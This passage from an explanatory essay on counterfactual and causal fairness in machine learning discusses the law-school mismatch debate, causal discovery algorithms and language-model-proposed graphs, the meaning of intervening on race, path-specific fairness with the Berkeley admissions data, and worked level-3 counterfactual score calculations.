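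Rothstein and Yoon (2008), in *Mismatch in Law School*, used two comparisons that they expected to be biased in opposite directions. The first compares students with similar credentials at more and less selective schools, which makes selective schools look too good if their students have unmeasured strengths. The second compares black and white students with the same credentials. The black students attend more selective schools, so any harm from selectivity, or mismatch, should appear as worse results for them. Anything else that lowers black students' results would appear the same way, so this comparison probably exaggerates mismatch. Neither comparison showed any effect on graduation or bar passage for black students with moderate or strong credentials. Effects on those with the weakest credentials remain possible.

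| Source | Effect of a more selective school on bar passage | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sander | Harmful through lower grades, with a smaller direct benefit | No hidden cause of both grades and bar passage |
| Ho | No detectable effect overall | No hidden differences between matched students |
| Ayres and Brooks | Harm not established | Few hidden differences among students whom their first choice admitted |
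| Rothstein and Yoon | Possible harm only for students with the weakest credentials | The two comparisons err in opposite directions |

Rothstein and Yoon's answer would be hard to express in a graph. An arrow from school to bar passage would be consistent with harm to some students and not others, but only the equation could specify which students are harmed.

More data have not ended the dispute. Sander and a colleague later obtained records of about 6,500 students at four law schools. In *Law-School "Mismatch" Is Worse Than We Thought*, on the website of the campaign group Students for Fair Admissions, Sander reports that mismatch was by far the best predictor of first-time bar results. But mismatch could predict these results without causing them, because students at different schools may still differ in unmeasured ways.

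Sander and Ho agree that going to a more selective school lowers a student's grades relative to classmates, and this effect is the arrow that matters most for the law-school example. An analyst who accepted it would add the school to the 2017 graphs, with arrows into it from race, GPA and LSAT and an arrow from it to FYA.

### Algorithms that learn a graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms look for a graph that fits the patterns in a dataset. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between two variables if they are unrelated, either overall or among people with the same values of some other variables. It then adds directions where the patterns allow, mainly by finding cases of A → B ← C. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) works similarly but allows for hidden common causes. GES (Greedy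 Equivalence Search) scores graphs on how well they fit, with a penalty for complexity, and adds or removes arrows while the score improves.

If the knowledge graph were true and PC had unlimited data on the five measured variables, PC would remove only the line between race and sex. It would draw arrows from both to GPA, LSAT and FYA, because race and sex are unrelated to each other but related to every score. So far this matches the 2017 graph. But PC assumes no hidden common causes, so it could not find knowledge and would leave undirected lines between the three scores. FCI would allow for knowledge, but it would leave open whether race affects the scores or only shares a hidden cause with them.

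In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran all three algorithms on the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income.

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex to income, and indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours |
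| GES | A much sparser graph, with a direct path from sex to income but no directed path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path only from marital status |

An auditor who ran only GES might report that race does not affect income, when the algorithm had only failed to find a path in these data. The dataset has no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so none of the algorithms could show their role. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each claim about fairness, listing the graphs they considered, the causes they left out and whether the claim holds in every graph. They do not claim that the three graphs are equally plausible. An expert still has to decide which graphs to compare, and Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for this. They also have not tested whether the cards help auditors.

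### Graphs from language models

A language model can propose arrows from what it has learned about the variables, without seeing any data. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested three ways of asking for them. The first asks about one pair of variables at a time, and the second asks for the effects of one variable at a time. Their own method asks for whole graphs:

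1. The model proposes three complete graphs from the names and descriptions of the variables.
2. A fixed formula ranks the graphs, and the model merges the best two, using only arrows that appear in at least one of them.
3. The model edits the result, removing arrows with weak support and adding any that are clearly missing.
4. A program removes any loops.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better. One test used a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Over five runs, the whole-graph method needed an average of 9.4 corrections to reach the reference graph, compared with 13.0 for asking about one variable at a time and 17.8 for asking about pairs.

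The method did worse on the path that mattered for fairness. In the reference graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume, and the effect is clearly negative. The researchers fitted linear equations to each proposed graph and checked whether they led to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 15 runs failed this check, including all five from the whole-graph method. In four of those five, the final graph had no arrows from sex, so the estimated effect was zero and the scores looked fair. Asking about pairs usually produced the opposite error, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score that is not in the reference graph. One run reversed the sign of the effect.

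Much of the loss of arrows from sex happened in the editing step. All the initial graphs had at least one such arrow, and after merging, four of the five runs still had one. In three of those four, the model then deleted every arrow from sex when asked to remove weak arrows. This step improved the graph's average accuracy, so someone looking only at accuracy would have kept the step. An expert therefore has to check the arrows from the protected attribute separately. In the law-school example, a language model may also have seen the 2017 graph in its training data, so if it proposed the same graph, that would not be independent support.

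### Combining several experts' graphs

When experts disagree, letting them vote on each arrow can produce a graph with a loop. Suppose one expert draws A → B → C, another draws B → C → A and a third draws C → A → B. The arrows A → B, B → C and C → A each get two votes out of three, and together they form a loop. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, cite a theorem that with three or more variables, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept every set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, decide each arrow on its own votes without favouring its inclusion or omission, and avoid just copying one expert.

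Zennaro and Ivanovska give up the third condition and consider arrows in order of their distance from the prediction, skipping any that would create a loop. They then use the lemma about non-descendants to make the predictor counterfactually fair. An analyst can remove the descendants of the protected attribute before or after the vote, and the order affects the result.

In one example, two professors, Alice and Bob, draw graphs for selecting PhD students, with gender as the protected attribute. Both think gender affects job experience and that a student's previous department affects their final mark. Only Alice thinks gender affects the choice of department. An arrow is kept only if both professors vote for it.

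- If removal comes first, every variable that either professor considers a descendant of gender has to go. Alice's graph rules out department, mark and job experience, leaving a predictor that uses only the cover letter.
- If the vote comes first, Alice's arrow from gender to department fails. The predictor can then use the department, the mark and the cover letter.

The second predictor is fair according to the combined graph, but if Alice is right about the department, the predictor is not guaranteed to be fair in reality.

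The same choice would have a drastic effect in the law-school example. If one of two experts drew an arrow from race to knowledge, removing descendants first would eliminate knowledge along with GPA and LSAT, leaving the predictor with nothing to distinguish students. Voting first would drop that arrow and keep knowledge. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give a lone dissenter and whom to count as an expert. The method combines only graphs, so the experts would still have to agree on equations. Another approach is to keep the models separate and look for a predictor that is approximately fair under each.

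### A coarser graph

Plecko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model reduces the number of questions by sorting variables into four groups: the protected attribute X, the outcome Y, confounders Z and mediators W. X does not affect the confounders but may be related to them through a shared cause. X may affect the mediators, which may in turn affect the outcome. The expert need not draw arrows within a group.

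One example applies the model to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race is the protected attribute, age and gender are confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. The tool classified non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. With the variables grouped this way, an analyst can ask how much of this gap comes directly from race, how much comes through criminal records, and how much reflects differences in age and gender, without having to decide whether juvenile offences affect prior offences.

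For the law-school data, an analyst interested in race could treat sex as a confounder, GPA and LSAT as mediators, and FYA as the outcome. Whether GPA affects LSAT would then no longer matter. But the basic model assumes that the mediators and the outcome have no hidden common cause, and in the knowledge graph, knowledge is such a cause. Plecko and Bareinboim discuss ways to relax this assumption, but an expert would still have to say where hidden causes are likely. The coarse graph also has no equations, so it cannot give an individual student's counterfactual scores.

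### Hard social science under the model

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has objected that causal methods are oversold in machine learning. According to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML…*, Lipton argued in a talk that these methods look elegant but require assumptions that researchers cannot support when they have many variables and no experiments. Drawing the graph does not resolve the difficult question about society. Hullman adds that experts would also have to agree on which effects of race are unfair, and some critics doubt that race can be a cause in the required sense.

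The mismatch dispute supports Lipton. Researchers spent years studying the same data, with a narrower question than the one in the 2017 graph, and still could not agree about one arrow.

Hullman still sees value in stating how the data might have arisen and trying to test it, even if this only clarifies what makes the problem hard. Ho also argues for spelling out assumptions, because other scholars can then judge whether to believe the estimates. For example, once Sander had drawn a diagram with arrows from tier to grades and from grades to bar passage, Ho could use them to explain why the earlier regressions should not have held grades constant. A predictor trained directly on GPA and LSAT also depends on assumptions about what those scores mean, but its designers may never write them down.

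This kind of criticism is possible only if the assumptions are reported with the result. Zanna and colleagues worry that the assumptions are often left out as results pass from analysts to auditors and managers. For example, an analyst might write that one algorithm found no path from race to income in a particular dataset, and a manager might later cite this as proof that race has no effect.

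## Deciding what a change of race or sex means and which effects are unfair

Experts who agreed on every arrow in the law-school graph could still disagree about whether a prediction is fair. The graph has a node for race, but it doesn't specify what would be different about a student whose race was different, or which effects of race are unfair. Both questions are partly moral, and an analyst has to answer them before calculating any counterfactual scores.

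### Three meanings of a change of race

The question of what LSAT score a black student would have received as a white student has several possible meanings. It could mean that the student had white ancestors, in which case anything that follows from being born into a different family could also change, including where the student grew up and went to school. It could mean that the student's history stayed the same but other people perceived the student as white. Race could also be treated as a bundle of social circumstances, such as neighbourhood, wealth, schooling and treatment by others, so that changing race means changing some or all of them.

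Hiring experiments usually change perceived race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The names changed what employers believed about the applicants without changing the applicants' upbringing.

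The same question arises for sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a man for being gay. The majority reasoned that the employer would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, so the man lost his job because of his sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides imagined changing only the employee's sex, but they disagreed about whether "attracted to men" or "attracted to the same sex" should stay fixed.

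### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to giving sex or race its own node. A causal arrow connects two things that exist separately, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks a moment later. Other explanations describe what something consists of, a relation they call constitutive. For example, it is summer in the Northern Hemisphere because it is August, but August does not cause summer. They argue that many supposed effects of sex or race are part of what it means to belong to that sex or race in our society.

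Their main illustration is religion. A causal graph might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", and an analyst could intervene to replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue. One Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if every Catholic switched to Saturday services, a practice that helps define the religion would disappear. In the model, "Catholic" would still be the same category with the same other effects.

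The argument is against modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one mechanism in a model while the others stay the same. Every intervention depends on this assumption because it replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. If part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women study mathematics, an analyst cannot remove that pattern and assume that the other effects of sex would stay the same.

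Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that sex discrimination would not be specially wrong if sex were only a physical trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social significance. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. On this view, the direct arrow from sex to admission matters morally only because of the social patterns that the graph shows as separate effects.

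They propose using diagrams of what constitutes a category to help decide which practices are wrong, but accept that the diagrams could not decide this without a moral theory. They also give no procedure for turning a diagram into a predictor, so a law school could not yet use their proposal to choose between two ways of forecasting grades.

### Choosing a counterfactual world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply a similar argument to the law-school graph in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They describe three views of race: that it is a biological category, that it does not exist, and that societies created it through history and power. They conclude that counterfactual fairness probably fits only the first, which they reject as scientifically outdated. If race does not exist, nobody can change it. If race is a social creation, they argue, an analyst cannot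 treat it as a property of one person and change it separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the category its purpose.

This last step is doubtful. Money is also a social creation, but having more of it changes what an individual can buy. Race could likewise affect individuals without being biological. The model would still need to specify which social facts change when race changes.

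Their other argument concerns the choice of counterfactual world. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed a theory in which a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its "if" clause is true. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider the claim that Nora would not have been denied admission if she had not been Latina. One could imagine a world in which Nora has the same grades, or one in which she puts in the same effort but gets different grades. It isn't obvious which world is more similar to ours, and the claim may be true in one and false in the other.

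A causal model's answer to this problem depends on the variables and equations people chose for it. The model holds the latent variables fixed and uses the equations to work out everything else. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that people make these choices from different standpoints, so the graph already contains a decision about which world to compare with ours.

Their account of counterfactual fairness contains a mistake. They describe it as changing race while everything else about the person stays the same, and their version of the formula uses a different group as evidence on each side, so it compares two people with identical records. The 2017 definition follows one person and allows GPA and LSAT to change with race. Their main question remains after this correction, because the analyst still has to decide what depends on race. They recommend that designers state which view of race they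 have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by treating race as a random variable.

### Replies to the objections

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which might be possible separately even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, changing the name on a job application is an intervention on perceived race. In their view, plausible chains of causes justify the claim that unfairness is real. An employer's prejudice might leave someone without a job, and the loss of income might then make that person default on a loan.

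Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race, and that appealing to perception merely makes race convenient to model. But a name experiment requires only that employers respond differently to different names, not that people agree about what race is. A stronger reason for caution is that the experiment tests only one of the many interventions that "race" is shorthand for.

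Silva argues that some aspects of race could have effects even if no single intervention controls them all. He therefore dismisses the claim that race cannot be a cause because no such intervention exists. He also quotes a jibe that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that either affects anyone's score on the SAT, a college entrance test. The jibe is about motives and doesn't refute anyone, but it shows why the question matters. If race could not be a cause by definition, nobody could say that it had lowered a student's test score.

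Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly argue that race cannot be separated from the things that constitute it, whereas Silva dismisses the argument that race is hard to manipulate. Mossé and colleagues answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann by using two models at different levels of detail. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red. Crimson is a kind of red, so a causal arrow between "red" and "crimson" would make no sense. But one model can have an arrow from the exact shade to pecking, and a simpler model can have one from the general colour to pecking. The simpler model is sound if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

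Race could similarly summarise many detailed facts about a person, including appearance, ancestry and schooling, and still be a cause in the simpler model. It works as a summary if different ways of changing race have about the same effect. On a résumé, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" alters the applicant's apparent race, and so may changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university. If employers respond quite differently to these two changes, race has no single effect on callbacks, and somebody has to decide how much each change should count. Mossé and colleagues accept that this is partly a moral decision.

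### The arrow from race to LSAT

The scored part of the LSAT is multiple choice, so changing the name on an answer sheet wouldn't change the score. The name experiments therefore offer little support for an arrow from race to LSAT. They better support an arrow from race to GPA, since professors often know whose work they are grading. Perceived race could still affect LSAT scores if, for example, teachers had expected less of the student since childhood, but then the imagined change would have to begin years before the test.

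The supplement to the 2017 paper models 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, a setting where perceived race makes more sense. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. Kusner and colleagues include race as a cause of arrests because it may affect whether an officer believes someone is a criminal. In this model, changing race can mean changing what the officer perceives during the stop. The race node in the law-school model has to represent something much broader.

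If race means ancestry, the arrow from race to LSAT can represent more, since a student born into a different family might have had better schools and more help preparing for the test. Under the bundle reading, schooling may be part of race, and the effect of race then depends on which part of the bundle changes. Suppose that better schooling would raise a student's score by three points, test preparation would raise it by two, and a change in perceived race on test day would not affect it. The effect of race could then range from zero to five points, depending on which of these the analyst changes, and race would fail Mossé and colleagues' test for a good summary.

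The equations require a broad reading of race. Knowledge is independent of race in the 2017 model, so the race coefficient captures the whole gap in LSAT scores between racial groups among students of the same sex. An analyst who uses this coefficient but says that the race node means only perceived race on test day is calculating the effect of a much larger change than the one described.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has less force against this arrow. Beliefs about which groups do well on tests may be part of what race means in a society. But a student belongs to a racial category before taking the LSAT, so their own score can hardly be part of what makes them a member. Mossé and colleagues make the same point about a job interview that hasn't yet happened. Counterfactual fairness also changes one person while leaving society as it is, as in the example of the single Catholic who skips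 Mass. The objection is stronger against treating race and schooling as separate nodes, because many people would count unequal schooling as part of what race is.

### Protecting the causes of race

If an analyst protects only the student's race, then under the lemma about non-descendants a predictor may use the mother's race. Suppose there are two racial groups, 95% of students in each share their mother's race, and a predictor adds c to the forecast of anyone with a white mother. White students' forecasts would then be higher on average by 0.95c − 0.05c = 0.9c, so the predictor would reproduce nearly all of a racial gap and still pass the test.

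The choice of protected attributes also determines whether family income can be used. A mother's race may affect her income, but her child's race is unlikely to. If only the student's race is protected, family income is a non-descendant and the lemma permits its use. If the mother's race is also protected, family income descends from a protected attribute and the lemma no longer permits its use, even though the graph is the same.

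In their paper on selection, Fawkes and colleagues treated ancestral closure, the protection of every cause of a protected attribute, as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. Silva denies that it is one and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph about it, which he and his co-authors added to the 2017 paper after a discussion with reviewers. In his view, after looking at the graph, analysts may protect all, some or none of the ancestors, as well as attributes that are not ancestors.

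Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, do make closure a rule. They imagine a regulator checking how a bank decides on loans. If religion is protected, they want the regulator to protect the parents' religion too, since a bank could use it as a proxy. They recognise that closure would not catch every proxy. For example, a bank's software might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates, and this input would not be connected to religion in the bank's own model. Their regulator therefore also checks statistically whether the inputs reveal protected attributes.

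Closure seems sensible for race and religion, but it can go too far for other attributes. If disability is protected and dangerous work can cause disability, closure would also make occupation protected, though a lender might have good reasons to consider it. Silva's more flexible position avoids this result, but it leaves the analyst to spot cases like mother's race.

### Fair and unfair routes

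Ordinary counterfactual fairness counts every effect of a protected attribute on a prediction as unfair, while path-specific fairness counts only the effects along selected causal paths. A law school might accept an effect of sex on GPA, if it believes that women earn higher grades by working harder, but object to an effect of sex on LSAT. When calculating how a prediction would change with a student's sex, it would then keep GPA as recorded and use the counterfactual value of LSAT.

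The supplement by Kusner and colleagues gives a formal version. The analyst lists all the unfair routes from A to the outcome. Let W be the observed attributes that lie on none of these routes, and let w be their recorded values for one person. The requirement is that, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′,

P(Ŷ(a, w, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, w, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The only difference from the ordinary definition is that an intervention keeps W at w on both sides. A predictor may therefore use W directly even if A affects it. If every attribute lies on an unfair route, W is empty and the two definitions are the same.

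### The Berkeley admissions case

The usual example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, report that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues examined the departments separately and found no significant pattern of lower admission rates for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Bickel and colleagues attributed the overall gap to wider social biases rather than to the admissions committees.

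The graph has two routes from gender to admission:

gender → department → admission  
gender → admission

Kusner and colleagues judge gender's effect on admission through department acceptable if the applicant controls the choice of department. An arrow directly from gender to admission would represent discrimination. Under path-specific fairness, a predictor could then use the department but not gender itself. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would not let the predictor use department either, because gender affects it.

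The judgement about department is open to dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the association of mathematics with men as part of the problem that fairness research ought to address. They doubt that it helps to know how women would fare in an imaginary world where men and women applied to mathematics at equal rates. The two sides are partly asking different questions. It makes sense to set the choice of department aside when asking whether admissions committees treated applicants differently because of their sex, but when asking whether women had an equal chance of graduate study, what led them to the departments they chose matters too.

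Even the narrower question is harder than it looks from the graph. In the 1970s, the statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor might affect both an applicant's choice of department and the decision. Bhadane and colleagues raised this objection again in 2025, giving department-specific technical skills as a possible example.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. A university has two departments. Half the men and half the women are suited to each, but men choose between the departments at random while women always choose the one that suits them. Both departments use the same admission probabilities:

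| Applicants to either department | Share suited to it | Chance of admission if suited | Chance if unsuited | Overall admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Women | 100% | 60% | None apply | 60% |

Men and women have equal admission rates in each department, yet a suitable female applicant is 20 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a suitable male applicant. Anyone comparing rates by department would miss this discrimination, because suitability is not in the records.

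Bhadane and colleagues test whether a direct effect of gender is needed to explain the Berkeley data when such hidden causes are possible. They use an inequality that Pearl published in 1995. To see where it comes from, suppose that gender has no direct effect on admission and no shared cause with department or admission, and consider one department d:

1. The department would make the same decision about each applicant whether that person was a man or a woman.
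2. The share of women who apply to d and get in cannot exceed the share of all people whom d would admit.
3. The share of men who apply to d and don't get in cannot exceed the share of all people whom d would reject.
4. The shares whom d would admit and reject add up to 1, so

P(D = d, Y = 1 | women) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | men) ≤ 1

Here D is the department, and Y is 1 if the applicant is admitted. The inequality must also hold with men and women swapped. If the data violate it, gender must have a direct effect, provided the other assumptions are right.

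Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given data from the six largest departments. None violated the inequality, so models with and without discrimination could both explain the data. They therefore call the fairness of the admissions undecidable from the available records.

The test could detect little except extreme cases. A department that attracts less than half of the men and less than half of the women cannot violate the inequality, however it treats its applicants. The invented university also passes the test, with a sum of 0.5 for each department. To learn more, an investigator would need information about applicants' qualifications or an experiment that changes the sex stated on applications.

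### Three ways to limit unfair effects

Researchers have turned judgements about which routes are fair into requirements in several ways. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues ask the analyst to name resolving variables, which the protected attribute affects in ways the analyst accepts. Every route from the protected attribute to the prediction must pass through a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable, the Berkeley graph passes if it has no direct arrow from sex to admission and fails if it has one. An analyst can check this requirement without writing any equations.

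Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), instead measure the average effect along the unfair routes and limit its size. For the direct route at Berkeley, one can imagine that women apply to the same departments as they actually did but state on the form that they are men. If there are no hidden causes, the average change in their chance of admission is

Σ_d [P(Y = 1 | D = d, men) − P(Y = 1 | D = d, women)] × P(D = d | women)

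This calculation does not need a full set of structural equations. But as Bhadane and colleagues point out, the average can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) applies the idea to individuals. The method infers a person's latent variables, removes the effects of the protected attribute along unfair routes, and bases the prediction on the corrected values. It can correct part of a score and keep the rest, which is useful if race affects the score by both fair and unfair routes. The method requires a detailed model of how each score arises.

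| Source | What the analyst chooses | Requirement | Result if two departments have opposite biases that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Resolving variables | Every route to the prediction passes through one | Fails |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Unfair routes | The average effect along them is small | Can pass |
| Chiappa | Unfair routes | They make no difference to an individual's prediction | Fails |

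None of the three methods determines which routes are fair. Chockler and Halpern would leave that decision to a regulator, who could approve certain inputs as "allowed variables" if a bank showed that it needed them for its business. In one difficult case they describe, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because such people have done well in the past, but this preference disadvantages African American applicants. Someone has to decide whether the predictive value of a university's rank justifies this effect.

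If the law school treats LSAT as a resolving variable, its predictor can use the scores directly, even if race affects them. If the school considers that effect unfair, it would have to correct each score or rely on latent variables. The predictions could therefore differ even with the same graph, equations and data.

### Holding race fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus (a co-author of the 2017 paper) and Stoyanovich avoid intervening on race. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation in place and vary the latent background conditions. They ask what could have been different for the same student to get another prediction, rather than what would have happened if the student had belonged to another race.

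They illustrate this with an employer who offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications. A majority applicant can get an offer without the qualifications, but a minority applicant can't. Comparing the qualifications each group needs for an offer reveals the discrimination without imagining a change in anyone's group.

To apply the method, an analyst takes four steps:

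1. Choose which latent conditions a person could change, and keep race and other unchangeable characteristics fixed.
2. Choose an "opportunity set", the variables that count as a person's opportunities.
3. Infer the person's latent values, draw alternatives for the changeable ones, and put them through the original equations.
4. Keep the cases that lead to a given prediction, and compare their opportunity variables with those of a reference group.

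The predictor satisfies their criterion of equal opportunity if the distributions match for every person and every prediction.

Bynum and colleagues tried this on a random sample of 5,000 students from the law-school data, reducing race to majority or minority and first-year grades to high or low. They tested four predictors: a random one, one that used all the available attributes, one that left out race and sex, and one that used only the error terms from equations for GPA and LSAT. The opportunity set contained only these error terms in one test and also the LSAT score in another. With LSAT included, all four predictors, including the random one, failed the criterion.

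The equation for LSAT explains this result. It has the form

LSAT = f(race, sex) + ε_L

Suppose ε_L has the same distribution in both racial groups, but f is five points lower for minority students of either sex. A random prediction is unrelated to ε_L, so selecting students with high predictions does not narrow the five-point gap. If the opportunity set contains only the error terms, a random predictor should pass. A predictor that uses only those error terms should also pass, as long as the analyst draws the terms' alternative values from the same distribution for everyone.

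Including LSAT in the opportunity set therefore makes the criterion sensitive to inequality that arose before any prediction. A law school cannot remove that inequality by choosing another predictor. It would need to change the causes of the unequal scores, or decide that the gap is morally acceptable and leave LSAT out of the set.

Because the method involves no intervention on race, it doesn't need the modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. It still needs an equation for how scores vary with race, and someone still has to decide what counts as an opportunity. The method can be used to compare the opportunities of two students of different races, but it can't be used to determine whether either student's own forecast would have been higher if they had belonged to the other group, which is the question the 2017 method addresses.

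## Writing the equations and computing one student's counterfactual scores

A causal graph is not enough to calculate a student's counterfactual scores, even if everyone accepts it. The analyst also has to specify how large each effect is and how it combines with everything else that goes into a score. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions for this step, each stronger than the one before and each allowing a predictor to use more of the student's record.

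### Three levels of assumption

At level 1, a predictor uses only observed variables that are not descendants of the protected attributes. The analyst doesn't need equations, but does need to know which variables race and sex can affect. In the law-school graphs, race and sex affect GPA, LSAT and FYA, so a level 1 predictor can use none of the five columns and would have to forecast the same first-year grade for everyone. LSAC's questionnaire could supply other inputs, such as family income, which is not a descendant if only the student's own race and sex are protected. But a predictor that gave higher scores to students from richer families and ignored grades would be hard to defend as fair.

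Level 1 is easily confused with fairness through unawareness. Rosenblatt and Witter implemented "Level 1" by leaving out race and sex and keeping GPA and LSAT, because in practice almost every variable depends on the protected attributes. Silva objects that the two approaches are opposites. He is right by the 2017 definition, under which level 1 excludes variables like GPA and LSAT because they depend on race and sex, so Rosenblatt and Witter's "Level 1" results are results for unawareness.

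At level 2, the analyst adds latent variables, such as knowledge (K), that affect the scores without completely determining them. Two students of the same race and sex with equal knowledge can still get different LSAT scores. The analyst infers K from each student's record and gives the predictor K instead of the record itself.

At level 3, the equations are deterministic. Each score is a part that depends on race and sex plus an error term, so the analyst can find the error by subtracting that part from the score. The error terms keep everything in the record except the effects of race and sex, which is why Kusner and colleagues say that level 3 extracts the most information. What they keep includes luck, such as a few fortunate guesses on the LSAT.

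### Abduction, action and prediction

Level 3 is the easier of the two to work through by hand. With R for race and S for sex, its equations are

GPA = b_G + r_G R + s_G S + ε_G  
LSAT = b_L + r_L R + s_L S + ε_L  
FYA = b_F + r_F R + s_F S + ε_F

Each b is a constant, and each r or s is a weight that the analyst estimates from the data. Kusner and colleagues fitted separate models to predict GPA and LSAT from race and sex. A student's residual, the recorded score minus the predicted one, is the estimate of the error. It measures roughly how far the student stands above or below others of the same race and sex.

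Take an invented student, Dana, with a GPA of 3.2 and an LSAT score of 34. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out sex and let R be 0 or 1, with Dana in group 1. Suppose the fitted equations are

GPA = 3.3 − 0.3R + ε_G  
LSAT = 37 − 6R + ε_L

The procedure that Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the latent variables from the record. Students in group 1 average 3.0 and 31, so Dana's errors are 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 and 34 − 31 = 3.
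2. Action: replace the equation for race with R = 0, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the same errors. Dana's GPA would have been 3.3 + 0.2 = 3.5, and her LSAT score would have been 37 + 3 = 40.

Dana is applying to law school, so she has no FYA yet and the analyst cannot compute ε_F. A predictor must therefore use the errors 0.2 and 3, which are the same whichever value R takes.

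Dana's counterfactual score is less individual than it looks, because it is her own score plus the average gap between the groups. The equations give race the same effect on every student, so everyone in group 1 gains exactly 0.3 grade points and six LSAT points when R changes to 0.

### Checking the additive form

If the errors are independent of race, as the error-term graph requires, LSAT scores must be equally spread out in every racial group, because race only moves the average. Wightman gives figures that allow a check. Among participants in the analysis of bar results, white students had a mean LSAT score of 37.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9, and black students had a mean of 29.4 with a standard deviation of 5.8. With more than 18,000 white and nearly 1,300 black students, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in spread. (The gap of 8.1 points between the means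 is also larger than the five to six points that Sander and Steinbuch report.)

Rosenblatt and Witter found a related problem when they fitted the level 3 equations. They divided students into four groups by race and sex, ranked everyone by residual, and tested whether the average rank was the same in each group. If the groups did not truly differ, differences as large as theirs would occur about 1.3% of the time for GPA and almost never for LSAT. Regression removes the average gaps between races and between sexes, so the remaining differences must come from the shapes of the distributions or from particular combinations of race and sex. They detected no difference between the groups in the level 2 estimates of K, but this does not support the assumption that knowledge is independent of race, because the race weights absorb any average gap in the scores, whatever its cause.

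An analyst can account for the groups' unequal spread by measuring each student's distance from their group's mean in standard deviations, as Silva does in one of his examples. On Wightman's figures, a black student who scored 34 is 4.6 points, or 0.79 standard deviations, above the mean for black students. The additive equation gives this student a counterfactual score of 37.5 + 4.6 = 42.1 as a white student, while the rescaled equation gives 37.5 + 0.79 × 4.9, or about 41.4.

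Both versions can produce impossible scores. The LSAT scale in the study stopped at 48, but in Dana's model anyone in group 1 who scored above 42 has a counterfactual score above the maximum. A third version avoids this by matching percentiles. If 79% of the student's own group scored lower, the counterfactual score is the one that 79% of the other group falls below. For a continuous score, Silva writes this as

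X = F_a⁻¹(U)

where U is the student's position within group a, from 0 to 1, and F_a⁻¹ converts a position into a score. An equation of this kind can reproduce any distribution of scores in each group, so it will always fit. Silva warns that its U is only a mathematical construct, and that nobody should take it for the real error term merely because the formula works.

### Adding an arrow from GPA to LSAT

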